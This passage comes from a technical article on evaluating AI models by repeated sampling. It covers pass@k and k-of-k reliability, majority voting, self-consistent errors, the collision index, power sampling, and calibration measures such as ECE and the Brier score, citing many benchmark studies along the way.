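| Projector only | 0% / 5.3% | 0% / 0% | 1.3% / 6.7% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% / 94.7% | 94.0% / 98.0% | 87.3% / 98.7% |
| All parts | 90.0% / 94.7% | 95.3% / 98.0% | 77.3% / 79.3% |

Training the encoder alone let the model solve most of the images, while training the language model alone left pass@1 near zero. The 14% for dot patterns may come from better guessing, since training teaches the model which kinds of answer are likely. These results are good evidence that the encoder's output lacked the necessary detail. They are weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that encoding an image and then reasoning in text is the wrong design, because the retrained model has that design and scores around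 90%. Gao and colleagues reply that the gains did not carry over to images in other styles, so the encoder may have memorised patterns instead of learning to recognise shapes.

Two other results complicate the paper's argument. Shrinking the hidden-word images raised accuracy, so a model that can resize images with a software tool should be able to read some of the words. Three worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass@32 on merged characters from 5% to 20%, or from two images to eight. The paper calls the benefit of the examples negligible, which is fair for most of the models and tasks but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro on merged characters.

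A plateau in pass@k therefore shows the limit of one model with one way of presenting the task. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard text-only maths problems, the research institute Epoch AI found that GPT-5's pass@k levelled off at a much higher score, though still below 50%. Later models have far exceeded that level.

### Video questions with up to 128 samples

In *Beyond Single-Sample*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured pass@k up to $k = 128$ on Video-MMMU, a benchmark of questions about videos. They compared a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, before and after training it on answers from a much larger model. With one sample per question, the trained model beat the original by 3.2 points, but as $k$ grew, both approached a similar ceiling.

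Li and colleagues conclude that training mainly made correct answers more frequent, so a user needs fewer attempts to get one. If so, $p$ rose on questions that the original model already answered correctly on occasion, and stayed at zero on the rest.

The shared ceiling is weak evidence for this, because a question counted as solved if any one of the samples picked the right option. Even with ten options per question, 128 random picks would include the right one more than 99.99% of the time, so two models of very different ability could reach the same ceiling. The difference at $k = 1$ is more informative.

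### Varying the computation instead of the draw

Ordinary sampling sends every attempt through the same layers and varies only the random choice of tokens. *Architectural Sampling* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2026) also varies the computation. It runs a block of three early layers in the language model two or four times before continuing through the remaining layers. Four positions for the block and two repeat counts give eight altered paths, and the normal path makes nine. The answer set contains one answer from each path. The model's weights do not change, and for a 32-layer model the nine answers take about as much computation as 10.5 ordinary ones.

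Across five Qwen models and twelve image benchmarks, this raised pass@9 by an average of 6.58 points over nine ordinary samples at the same temperature, and it did better in 55 of the 60 comparisons. The average gain ranged from 1.1 points for Qwen3.5-VL-2B to 12.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. When Singh and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-VL-8B five times, scores varied by only a few tenths of a point, so sampling noise does not explain the difference.

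Guessing might explain part of the gain from altered paths. Nine random picks among four options include the right one 92.5% of the time. On MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B had a pass@9 of 58.9% with ordinary samples and 82.7% with altered paths, both below the score from random guessing. Nine ordinary samples probably repeat the same letter on most questions, which keeps pass@9 close to single-answer accuracy. Anything that makes the letters more varied will raise pass@9, including damage to the model's computation.

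If scatter is part of the explanation, the gains should be smaller where guessing is harder, and they are. They average 7.9 points on the five benchmarks that are entirely multiple choice and 2.4 points on the two counting benchmarks, where the answer is a number. This comparison is only suggestive, because ordinary sampling already scored above 94% on one of the counting benchmarks, which left little room for improvement.

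The baseline also looks too low. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) reports 65.0% on MMStar for Qwen3-VL-8B with a single direct answer, six points more than Singh and colleagues got with nine tries. Pass@9 can't be lower than single-answer accuracy under the same conditions, so the two procedures must differ. One possible reason for the gap is that Singh and colleagues stopped multiple-choice answers after 32 tokens, so a model that starts by explaining itself may be cut off before it gives a letter. If the altered paths produce a letter sooner, some of the gain comes from finishing within the limit rather than from better answers.

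Some evidence suggests that the altered paths do more than vary the answers at random. Singh and colleagues used them to train two models without reference answers, rewarding each sample for agreeing with the majority of its group. In all 12 comparisons, accuracy was 0.1 to 15.3 points higher than after the same training with ordinary samples, which random variation would be unlikely to produce. The most useful missing figure is the accuracy of a majority vote over the nine answers, which would show how much of the higher pass@9 a user could benefit from.

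### Choosing one answer from the set

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can identify the correct answer among the k samples. For a visual question, such as reading a gauge, that usually means looking at the image again, and a person who can do that reliably could have answered the question without the model.

The simplest automatic way to pick one answer from the samples is a majority vote. On the blurred gauge from the first section, the model answers "2", the correct reading, with a probability of about 0.3 and "3" with a probability of about 0.6. Ten samples include at least one "2" 97% of the time, but the vote usually goes to "3". With more samples, pass@k approaches 100% and the accuracy of the vote approaches zero. Voting helps when the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below one half. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads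 the other 60% over many wrong answers, the right answer will usually win the vote.

Best-of-n selection scores each of $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which can come from the model's own token confidence or from a second model, the verifier. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, compared these methods on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. The table gives accuracy for three open models, all now old:

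| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mulberry-8B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 38.1% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Best of n, own confidence | 42.4% | 35.7% | 41.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.2% | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Best of n, verifier | 47.1% | 37.1% | 43.3% |

Choosing by the model's own confidence was the worst of the three selection methods for every model. The verifier did better, but the verifier was Gemini 2, which got 61% on the same questions by itself, so part of its advantage may be that it could answer more of the questions correctly. For InternVL2.5-8B, a single chain of reasoning scored higher than every method of choosing among several. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test of about 210 questions, which gives each a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

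Voting had a larger effect on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, raising the same three models' scores by 8.5 to 10.4 points over a single chain. On MMBench, which mostly tests recognising what is in a picture, Ahmadpour and colleagues report little benefit. Their category results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B add up to 132 right answers out of 162 when it answered directly, 128 with one chain, 129 with best-of-n and 140 with voting. Voting's lead of eight answers over direct answering could be luck on such a small test. Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that voting cannot repair a visual mistake because every chain starts from the same misreading.

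The larger study by Sammani and colleagues seems to agree at first. Voting raised Qwen3-VL-2B from 35% to 64% on WeMath, a set of maths problems with images. On RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes, the same method lowered its score slightly, from 65.1% to 64.3%. But these comparisons change two things at once, because the baseline answers directly and the voting method first writes out a chain of reasoning for each vote. Their results also include single chains, which makes it possible to separate the two. These are the average effects over the seven Qwen models in the study:

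| Change | WeMath | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|
| From a direct answer to one chain of reasoning | +11.4 points | −2.5 points |
| From one chain to a vote over several | +3.2 points | +2.2 points |

Voting helped nearly as much on the perception benchmark as on the maths one, but it added only two or three points on each, far less than a typical rise in pass@k. Written reasoning lowered perception scores, and voting roughly made up the loss. Voting can therefore help on perceptual questions, at least on those where the reasoning chains disagree.

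Baxevanakis and Yang (2026), in *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, tried two better selectors that might close that gap, using 4,651 school exam questions in 11 languages, each presented as an image. One selector had the answering model grade its own chains of reasoning, and the other was a separate model trained to judge reasoning about images. Both kept the vote's answer when at least five of eight samples agreed and rescored the samples otherwise.

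Neither selector reliably beat voting. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, voting and self-grading both scored 65.6%, and the trained judge scored 66.1%, a difference within sampling error. For the newer Qwen3.5-4B, voting scored 81.5% and both selectors did slightly worse. Inaccurate grades help to explain these results, since the chains that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated and gave a perfect score were right only 40% of the time.

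Going from 8 to 16 samples also did little, giving Qwen3.5-4B only seven more correct answers. Raising the maximum sample length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens gave it 171 more, because many samples had been running out of tokens before reaching an answer. An evaluator who sees pass@k or voting accuracy rise with $k$ should therefore check how many samples contain an answer.

### How often every answer is right

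Published k-of-k results for visual tasks are scarce. All the studies above drew several answers per question, but none reports how often every answer was right. Baxevanakis and Yang come closest, with a table of how many of the eight samples gave the same letter. They label the table as Qwen3.5-4B, but its accuracies average 65.8%, which is much closer to the 65.6% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored by voting than to Qwen3.5-4B's 81.5%. The counts per language also match Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

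All eight samples agreed on 30.9% of the questions, and 90.2% of those shared answers were right, so eight-of-eight reliability was about 28%. Based on the same table, pass@8 must be between 66% and 94%. The lower limit holds because a right majority answer requires at least one right sample. The upper limit holds because all eight samples gave the same wrong letter on 3% of the questions, and no sample gave a readable answer on another 2.7%.

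For comparison, the table below includes GPT-4o's τ-bench results from the previous section and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the merged Chinese characters:

| Model and task | $k$ | pass@1 | pass@k | k-of-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, exam questions as images | 8 | about 63% | 66% to 94% | about 28% |
| GPT-4o, retail customer service (not visual) | 8 | about 61% | – | about 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, merged characters | 32 | 2.5% | 5% | at most 2.5% |

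The 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is approximate because it comes from a separate run with a slightly better prompt. The last figure for Gemini follows from the definitions, because k-of-k reliability cannot exceed pass@1.

The first two rows are surprisingly similar for such different tasks. If the exam questions were all equally hard for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its eight-of-eight reliability would be only 2.5%. The actual figure is higher, so, like GPT-4o, the model must answer some questions consistently and many others erratically. But a single visual result from one small, old model is weak evidence of what current models can do.

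K-of-k reliability also depends partly on formatting, because one sample that runs out of tokens is enough to fail a question. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 34% of the English questions had no readable answer in any of the eight samples, compared with at most 0.4% in any other language. A longer token limit might raise the model's reliability in English without changing how well it reads images.

Consistency also varies with the type of question. Li and colleagues sampled a large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, repeatedly on eight types of task and gave each response a quality score from 0 to 1. Scores for the same question had a standard deviation of 0.07 on multiple-choice questions and 0.15 on open-ended questions about what a video shows. These figures are rough, since there were only 200 responses in total, but they suggest that reliability on multiple-choice benchmarks may overstate reliability on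 open-ended questions.

### Changing the question instead of repeating it

Some visual benchmarks also give credit only when several answers are all right, but they change the question each time. MMBench's circular evaluation asks a multiple-choice question several times, shifting the options by one place each time. DynaMath generates variants of visual maths problems, for instance by changing a number or redrawing a graph. Its worst-case accuracy is the share of problems for which the model gets every variant right. These scores are easy to mistake for k-of-k reliability, which is measured by repeating the same question unchanged.

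Repeating a question measures how much the outcome depends on the random draw. Changing it measures how much the outcome depends on details that should not matter, or on which values appear in the image. If a model answers each of $m$ variants once, with success probabilities $p_1$ to $p_m$, the chance that all the answers are right is

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m$$

This equals $p^m$ only if every variant is equally hard for the model.

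Suppose ten photographs show the same gauge with the needle in ten positions. One model always reads nine of the positions correctly and always misreads the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, and so is its ten-of-ten reliability, because it never changes its answer to a given photograph. Its all-variants score, which requires reading all ten photographs correctly in one pass, is zero. Another model has a 90% chance of reading each photograph correctly on any attempt. Its ten-of-ten reliability is 35%, and so is its expected all-variants score. Both random and systematic errors lower the all-variants score, so an evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to sample each variant several times.

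Moving the options also exposes a model that always answers "C" to questions it cannot solve, which repeating the question with the options in the same order cannot do. With four options, circular evaluation puts the right answer under each letter once, so this model gets three of the four versions wrong and receives no credit. A model that guesses at random would pass all four versions only 0.4% of the time.

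k-of-k reliability is the relevant measure for someone who asks about the same photograph repeatedly. A plant that photographs its gauge every hour also needs the all-variants score, because the needle moves between photographs.

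## When samples agree on a wrong answer

In the previous section's exam test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same letter in all eight samples on 31% of the questions, and about one in ten of those unanimous answers was wrong. Without the answer key, a reader can't tell which ones from the samples alone. Agreement is a popular measure of confidence, but how reliable it is depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes.

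### Why people treat agreement as confidence

A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so a model's samples should agree when it can solve the question and differ when it is guessing. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) uses this idea to train a video model on its own answers. In path-drawing tasks, the training keeps a path only if at least nine of ten attempts follow it.

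Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer, as before, and $\beta$ the probability of the most likely wrong answer. The right answer's *lead* is $p-\beta$. With enough samples, the most common answer is right if the lead is positive and wrong if it is negative. Agreement approaches the larger of $p$ and $\beta$, so if one answer has a probability of 0.9, agreement approaches 0.9 whether that answer is right or wrong.

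Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out how much the errors must scatter before agreement proves anything. Suppose the leading wrong answer never takes more than a fraction $s$ of all the wrong answers. If the most common answer is wrong, then

$$\text{agreement} = \beta \le s(1-p) \le s$$

Any agreement above $s$ therefore means the most common answer is right, but measuring $s$ requires an answer key. If a model's errors always split evenly among three wrong answers, $s$ is one third, and an agreement of 0.4 is enough to show that the most common answer is right. If its errors are always the same wrong answer, $s$ is 1, and no level of agreement is enough.

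The result also assumes many independent samples. With few samples, measured agreement is too high on average, because chance helps determine which answer is most common. For a model that gives each of two answers half the time, the true agreement is 0.5, but the average measured over sets of five samples is 0.69.

When some samples are right and others are wrong, they always disagree, so low agreement is a fair warning. When all the samples are wrong, they disagree only if the model makes different mistakes. If it makes the same mistake every time, agreement is 1.0, as it was for both the sharp photograph and the unusual scale in the gauge example, and drawing more samples does not reveal the error.

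Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always answers 60 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and varies its answers to the other 30. A unanimous answer is then right 86% of the time. On a harder set, with 20 questions always right and 20 always wrong in the same way, a unanimous answer is right only half the time, although agreement is 1.0 in both cases.

### Detecting self-consistent errors

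In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing methods find such errors in text-only models. When a model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They counted two answers as having the same meaning if a separate language model judged that each implied the other. The test is strict, but an error can pass it without being fully consistent. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would pass 46% of the time.

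One of the methods they tested was *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "2 bar" and "two bar" count as one, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them. On the blurred gauge, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. On the unusual scale, where all ten readings were "3", it is zero, the value that is supposed to indicate a reliable answer.

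Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset, one with only self-consistent errors and one with the same number of inconsistent errors, and mixed each with an equal number of right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. The table gives the range over four models and two datasets:

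| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

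The collapse of semantic entropy largely results from how the test selects errors. These errors were chosen because their samples agreed, while the samples for some right answers varied, so the errors look more certain than those answers. The other rows are more informative because those methods do not compare samples. Token probability and self-assessment also did much worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the model is confident in these answers by several measures.

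Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling cannot detect. All nine models are now old, and Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors.

### How often high agreement goes with a wrong answer

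*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on harder text-only questions, using 265,000 samples that participants in a graduate course had drawn from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model, gpt-4.1, had agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results.

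Agreement barely helped identify this model's right answers. The majority answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time at high agreement, which implies about 35% at lower agreement. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini had lower average agreement (0.82 against 0.89) and slightly higher accuracy on the same questions. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the share of wrong answers at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%.

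The data have several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Some GPQA questions may also have a wrong answer key. Ding repeated the comparison with known model versions from April 2025, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. Average agreement was again 0.89 for the larger model and 0.82 for the smaller one, and both got 48% right. The rerun supports the finding that the larger model was more consistent without being more accurate, but it was too small to confirm that the larger model's agreement was a worse guide to correctness.

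Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across all the orders on only 56% of questions, and gpt-4.1-mini's on 35%. A model that chooses an option partly because of its position can repeat that answer 50 times, even if it would choose a different one in another order.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Despite the title, the models answered text-only financial questions rather than judging other answers. The study changed the questions, for instance by rewording them, translating them or reordering the options, instead of sampling repeated answers to the same question. It used three variants of each kind. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the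 same wrong answer to every variant.

This 60% is the share of wrong answers that were highly consistent, while Ding's 48% is the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong. These two measures can differ greatly. In the financial test, consistency was high in 90% of cases, and only 5.8% of those answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Consistency was therefore a useful filter for these models, but it left most of their errors in place because it removed so few answers. The counts also overstate the amount of evidence because the same question appears once for each kind of change.

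The evidence is mixed on whether comparing different models' answers helps to avoid repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found much more overlap. gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, while their usual preferences among the options would predict about five. Zhang and colleagues found that their two models shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many as would be expected if the models erred independently. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because certain questions are hard for every model and multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used open-ended answers, which leave more room for models to err differently.

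### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models are usually more accurate, but their errors may also be more uniform. Comparing two different models cannot settle this, because they differ in training and size as well as in reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model family that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models, on 1,171 questions from five text-only benchmarks. Each model answered each question eight times, and Qwen3 did so in each mode. This gave 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

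The main measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the same question's samples are identical. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Seven of the ten readings of the blurred gauge were wrong. Six were "3" and one was "4", so the index is $(6 \times 5 + 1 \times 0)/(7 \times 6)$, or 0.71. If the seven had been split three, two and two among three values, it would have been 0.24. Right answers do not enter the formula, so the index can rise even as accuracy improves. Althoubi averaged it over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

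Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, two model sizes on five benchmarks. It also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right. Each cell gives the figure with reasoning off, then on:

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 11% / 3% | 12% / 3% |
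| AIME | 0.14 / 0.26 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 80% / 17% | 79% / 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.59 | 31% / 6% | 31% / 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 47% / 34% | 39% / 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 21% / 15% | 19% / 11% |

The first three benchmarks are maths problems with open-ended answers, and the last two are multiple choice. A high index on multiple-choice questions is partly due to chance, since two random wrong answers to a four-option question match a third of the time. For this reason, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) argues for comparing agreement among wrong answers with chance baselines. Even with reasoning off, though, the index was nearly twice the chance level on GPQA Diamond and more than five times the chance level on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options.

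Harder questions explain little of the increase in the index. Reasoning corrects many errors, so the questions that remain wrong are harder, and hard questions may produce more uniform mistakes. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 questions with reasoning off and on only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on the questions where both modes had at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions. The index rose in all of the other nine, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 in the original analysis.

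The consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than any single result, because the 95% interval included zero in six of the nine matched comparisons. But the ten original comparisons come from only two models in one family, so they are not ten independent tests.

The more uniform errors did little overall to reduce the benefit of majority voting. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on, removing just under a third of the errors in both cases. Reasoning makes a wrong majority harder to overturn because the errors are more alike, but it also leaves fewer questions on which the right answer is in the minority. Across the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

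On questions where one to three of the eight samples were right, the 8B model's vote picked the right answer 13% of the time with reasoning off and 7% with it on. For the 32B model, the rates were 20% and 15%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

Reasoning had a clearer, though still modest, effect on agreement as a confidence score. Outside MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered agreement's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. Althoubi tried seven methods of weighting the votes by other kinds of confidence on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

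### The lead over the strongest wrong answer

Voting can get worse even as right answers become more common, because it depends on the right answer's lead over the most common wrong one. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this with power sampling in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Power sampling favours responses to which the model already gives high probability, by raising the probability of each complete response to a power above 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

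Suppose a model reaches the right answer by three different chains of reasoning, each with a probability of 12%. A single chain with a probability of 20% leads to the strongest wrong answer, and the other 44% is spread over 44 chains that each give a different wrong answer. Squaring and rescaling changes the totals as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | All other answers | Lead |
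|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 36% | 20% | 44% | 16 points |
| Probabilities squared | 49% | 46% | 5% | 4 points |

The right answer is now more likely in any one sample, so pass@k rises for every $k$. But a vote over 100 samples would pick it only about 65% of the time, compared with 99% before. Squaring removes most of the scattered errors' probability, and the strongest wrong answer gains more than the right one because it comes from the single most likely chain. At the fourth power, the wrong answer would win outright, with 72%.

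Yang and colleagues used the fourth power with three models on three text benchmarks, and voting accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 points. In the case they examined in detail, the average probability of a right answer rose while its average lead shrank, as in the example. They reversed the losses with a milder weighting that uses each response's rank instead of its raw probability. A higher pass@k, or even higher single-answer accuracy, therefore doesn't guarantee a better vote.

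On hard questions, the lead is often negative to begin with. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared voting with a single sample for two small text models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other model, which was close to guessing. Total accuracy did not necessarily fall, because voting could remove only the small chance of a right answer that each of these questions had. Voting can lower that chance by at most 30 percentage points on the blurred gauge, but can raise it by up to 40 on a question where the right answer leads with 60%.

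Agreement among samples did not show on which questions voting would hurt accuracy. Using agreement to decide when to vote changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always voting over 64 samples.

The vote between a right and a wrong answer can be very close on images too. *VisConf* (2026), which proposes a way to weight votes on visual questions, gives an example in which a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, estimated how much of a picture two people on a bench occupy. Of 32 samples, 16 chose more than half, 15 gave the right answer of less than 30%, and one chose another option. In many of the wrong responses, the model inferred that the people must fill most of the picture because they were its main subject. The agreement of 0.5 is at least a warning here, unlike the full agreement in the errors above.

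### Repeated errors on images and video

Studies of images and video have measured repeated errors in other ways. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 1,001 multiple-choice questions about short clips. The clips never show the answers directly, so the model has to infer them from cues such as where a person is looking. All three runs gave the same answer to 794 questions.

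These results give a lower limit on unanimous errors. The best run was wrong on about 330 questions. Even if it missed all 207 questions on which the runs disagreed, at least 123 of its errors were on questions where they agreed, or 15% of those questions. If it got half the disputed questions right, the figure would be about 29%. The runs used temperature 0, which makes agreement more likely than ordinary sampling does, so these figures may not hold at higher temperatures.

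Saluru sent the disputed questions to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4%. This could not correct any unanimous errors, because those questions were not sent to the second model. On a separate test of 172 questions, majority voting scored 77.4%, less than a point (about two questions) below the three runs' average of 78.3%. Saluru reports that voting hurt on this test, comparing it with the best single run, which scored 80.2%, but nobody knows in advance which run will be best.

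*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) studied how Qwen3-VL-4B reads phone screenshots and lists the text, icons and buttons on them. When the model misread an element in one session, it misread it again in another 73% of the time, compared with 31% if errors had been independent. When it got the same piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text both times in 99% of cases.

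Both figures come from greedy decoding, and the simulated phone draws a repeated screen identically, so some of the repetition is the same input producing the same output. A test at a temperature of 0.7 provides better evidence, and misreadings still recurred 61% of the time, compared with the 30% expected if errors were independent. However, most misreadings were omitted elements, so this shows that the model fails in the same places, not that it always gives the same wrong answer.

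If a model repeats an error on the same image, changing the image may expose the error. *HEDGE* (2025) describes a version of semantic entropy for visual questions that compares the spread of answers on the original image with the spread on an altered one. But an alteration such as blurring may remove the detail needed to answer the question. Khanbayov and Kurban avoided this problem for charts by drawing the same data in eight styles that leave the right answer unchanged.

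Each of the three small open models tested gave at least two different answers on 59% to 73% of the charts, even with greedy decoding. Agreement across styles was a better guide to correctness than agreement across samples of one chart. But on charts where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up a median of 67% to 75% of all the wrong answers. The share was higher on about half of those charts, so an agreement threshold of 0.75 would not guarantee a right answer.

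Different vision models can also make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identifies 11 questions on which three models were all wrong with high confidence and barely responded to changes in the image. The questions were chosen for these features, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

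## Stated confidence on hard questions

Resampling cannot expose an error that a model makes every time, so evaluators also look at the model's stated confidence. This confidence is useful only if it falls when the model is likely to be wrong, but on hard questions it often stays high.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's mean confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions (the figures are invented):

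| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 30 points too high |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points too high |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 10 points too low |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average size of the gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\right|$$

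Here $N$ is the total number of answers, and group $m$ has $n_m$ answers with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}_m$. In the example, ECE is 22 points. Overconfidence is 20 points (mean confidence of 74% minus accuracy of 54%), because the group whose confidence is below its accuracy cancels part of the other gaps. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in different groups don't cancel.

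The root-mean-square (RMS) form squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\left(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\right)^2}$$

This gives 24 points in the example. The RMS form gives large gaps more weight and is never smaller than ECE. Neither can be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

Measures of calibration error that group answers by confidence depend on the size of the groups. Very wide groups can hide errors because overconfident answers cancel out underconfident ones. Groups with very few answers show error even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives 50% confidence to each of ten answers, chance alone produces an average gap of about 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

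Neither measures ranking, so a model that is right on 20% of questions and writes "20%" after every answer gets a perfect score of zero. The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, avoids this by comparing each answer's confidence $c_i$ with its grade $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A model with 20% accuracy that always writes "20%" scores 0.16. Another model with the same accuracy might write "40%" on half the questions and get 40% of those right, then write "0%" on the other half and get them all wrong. Both models have zero calibration error, but the second has a Brier score of 0.12 because its confidence partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

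When every answer in a group has the same stated confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts, where $a$ is overall accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{RMS}^2 + a(1-a) - \text{Var}(\text{acc}_m)$$

The first part is miscalibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. The third, the variance of accuracy between groups, is subtracted, so the score improves when a model's confidence separates questions it can answer from questions it cannot. For the model in the table, the parts are 0.058, 0.248 and 0.008, which gives a score of 0.298. The model would have done better, scoring 0.248, if it had written "54%" every time.

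### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very hard academic questions, also called Humanity's Last Exam, to replace benchmarks that models had nearly mastered. The set started with 3,000 questions and now has 2,500. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, reports accuracy and RMS calibration error. Each model is prompted for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. When the exam came out, the leaderboard showed calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%.

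The table below adds recent leaderboard entries to the results for the final question set, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The last column is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is the error the model would have had if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

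| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
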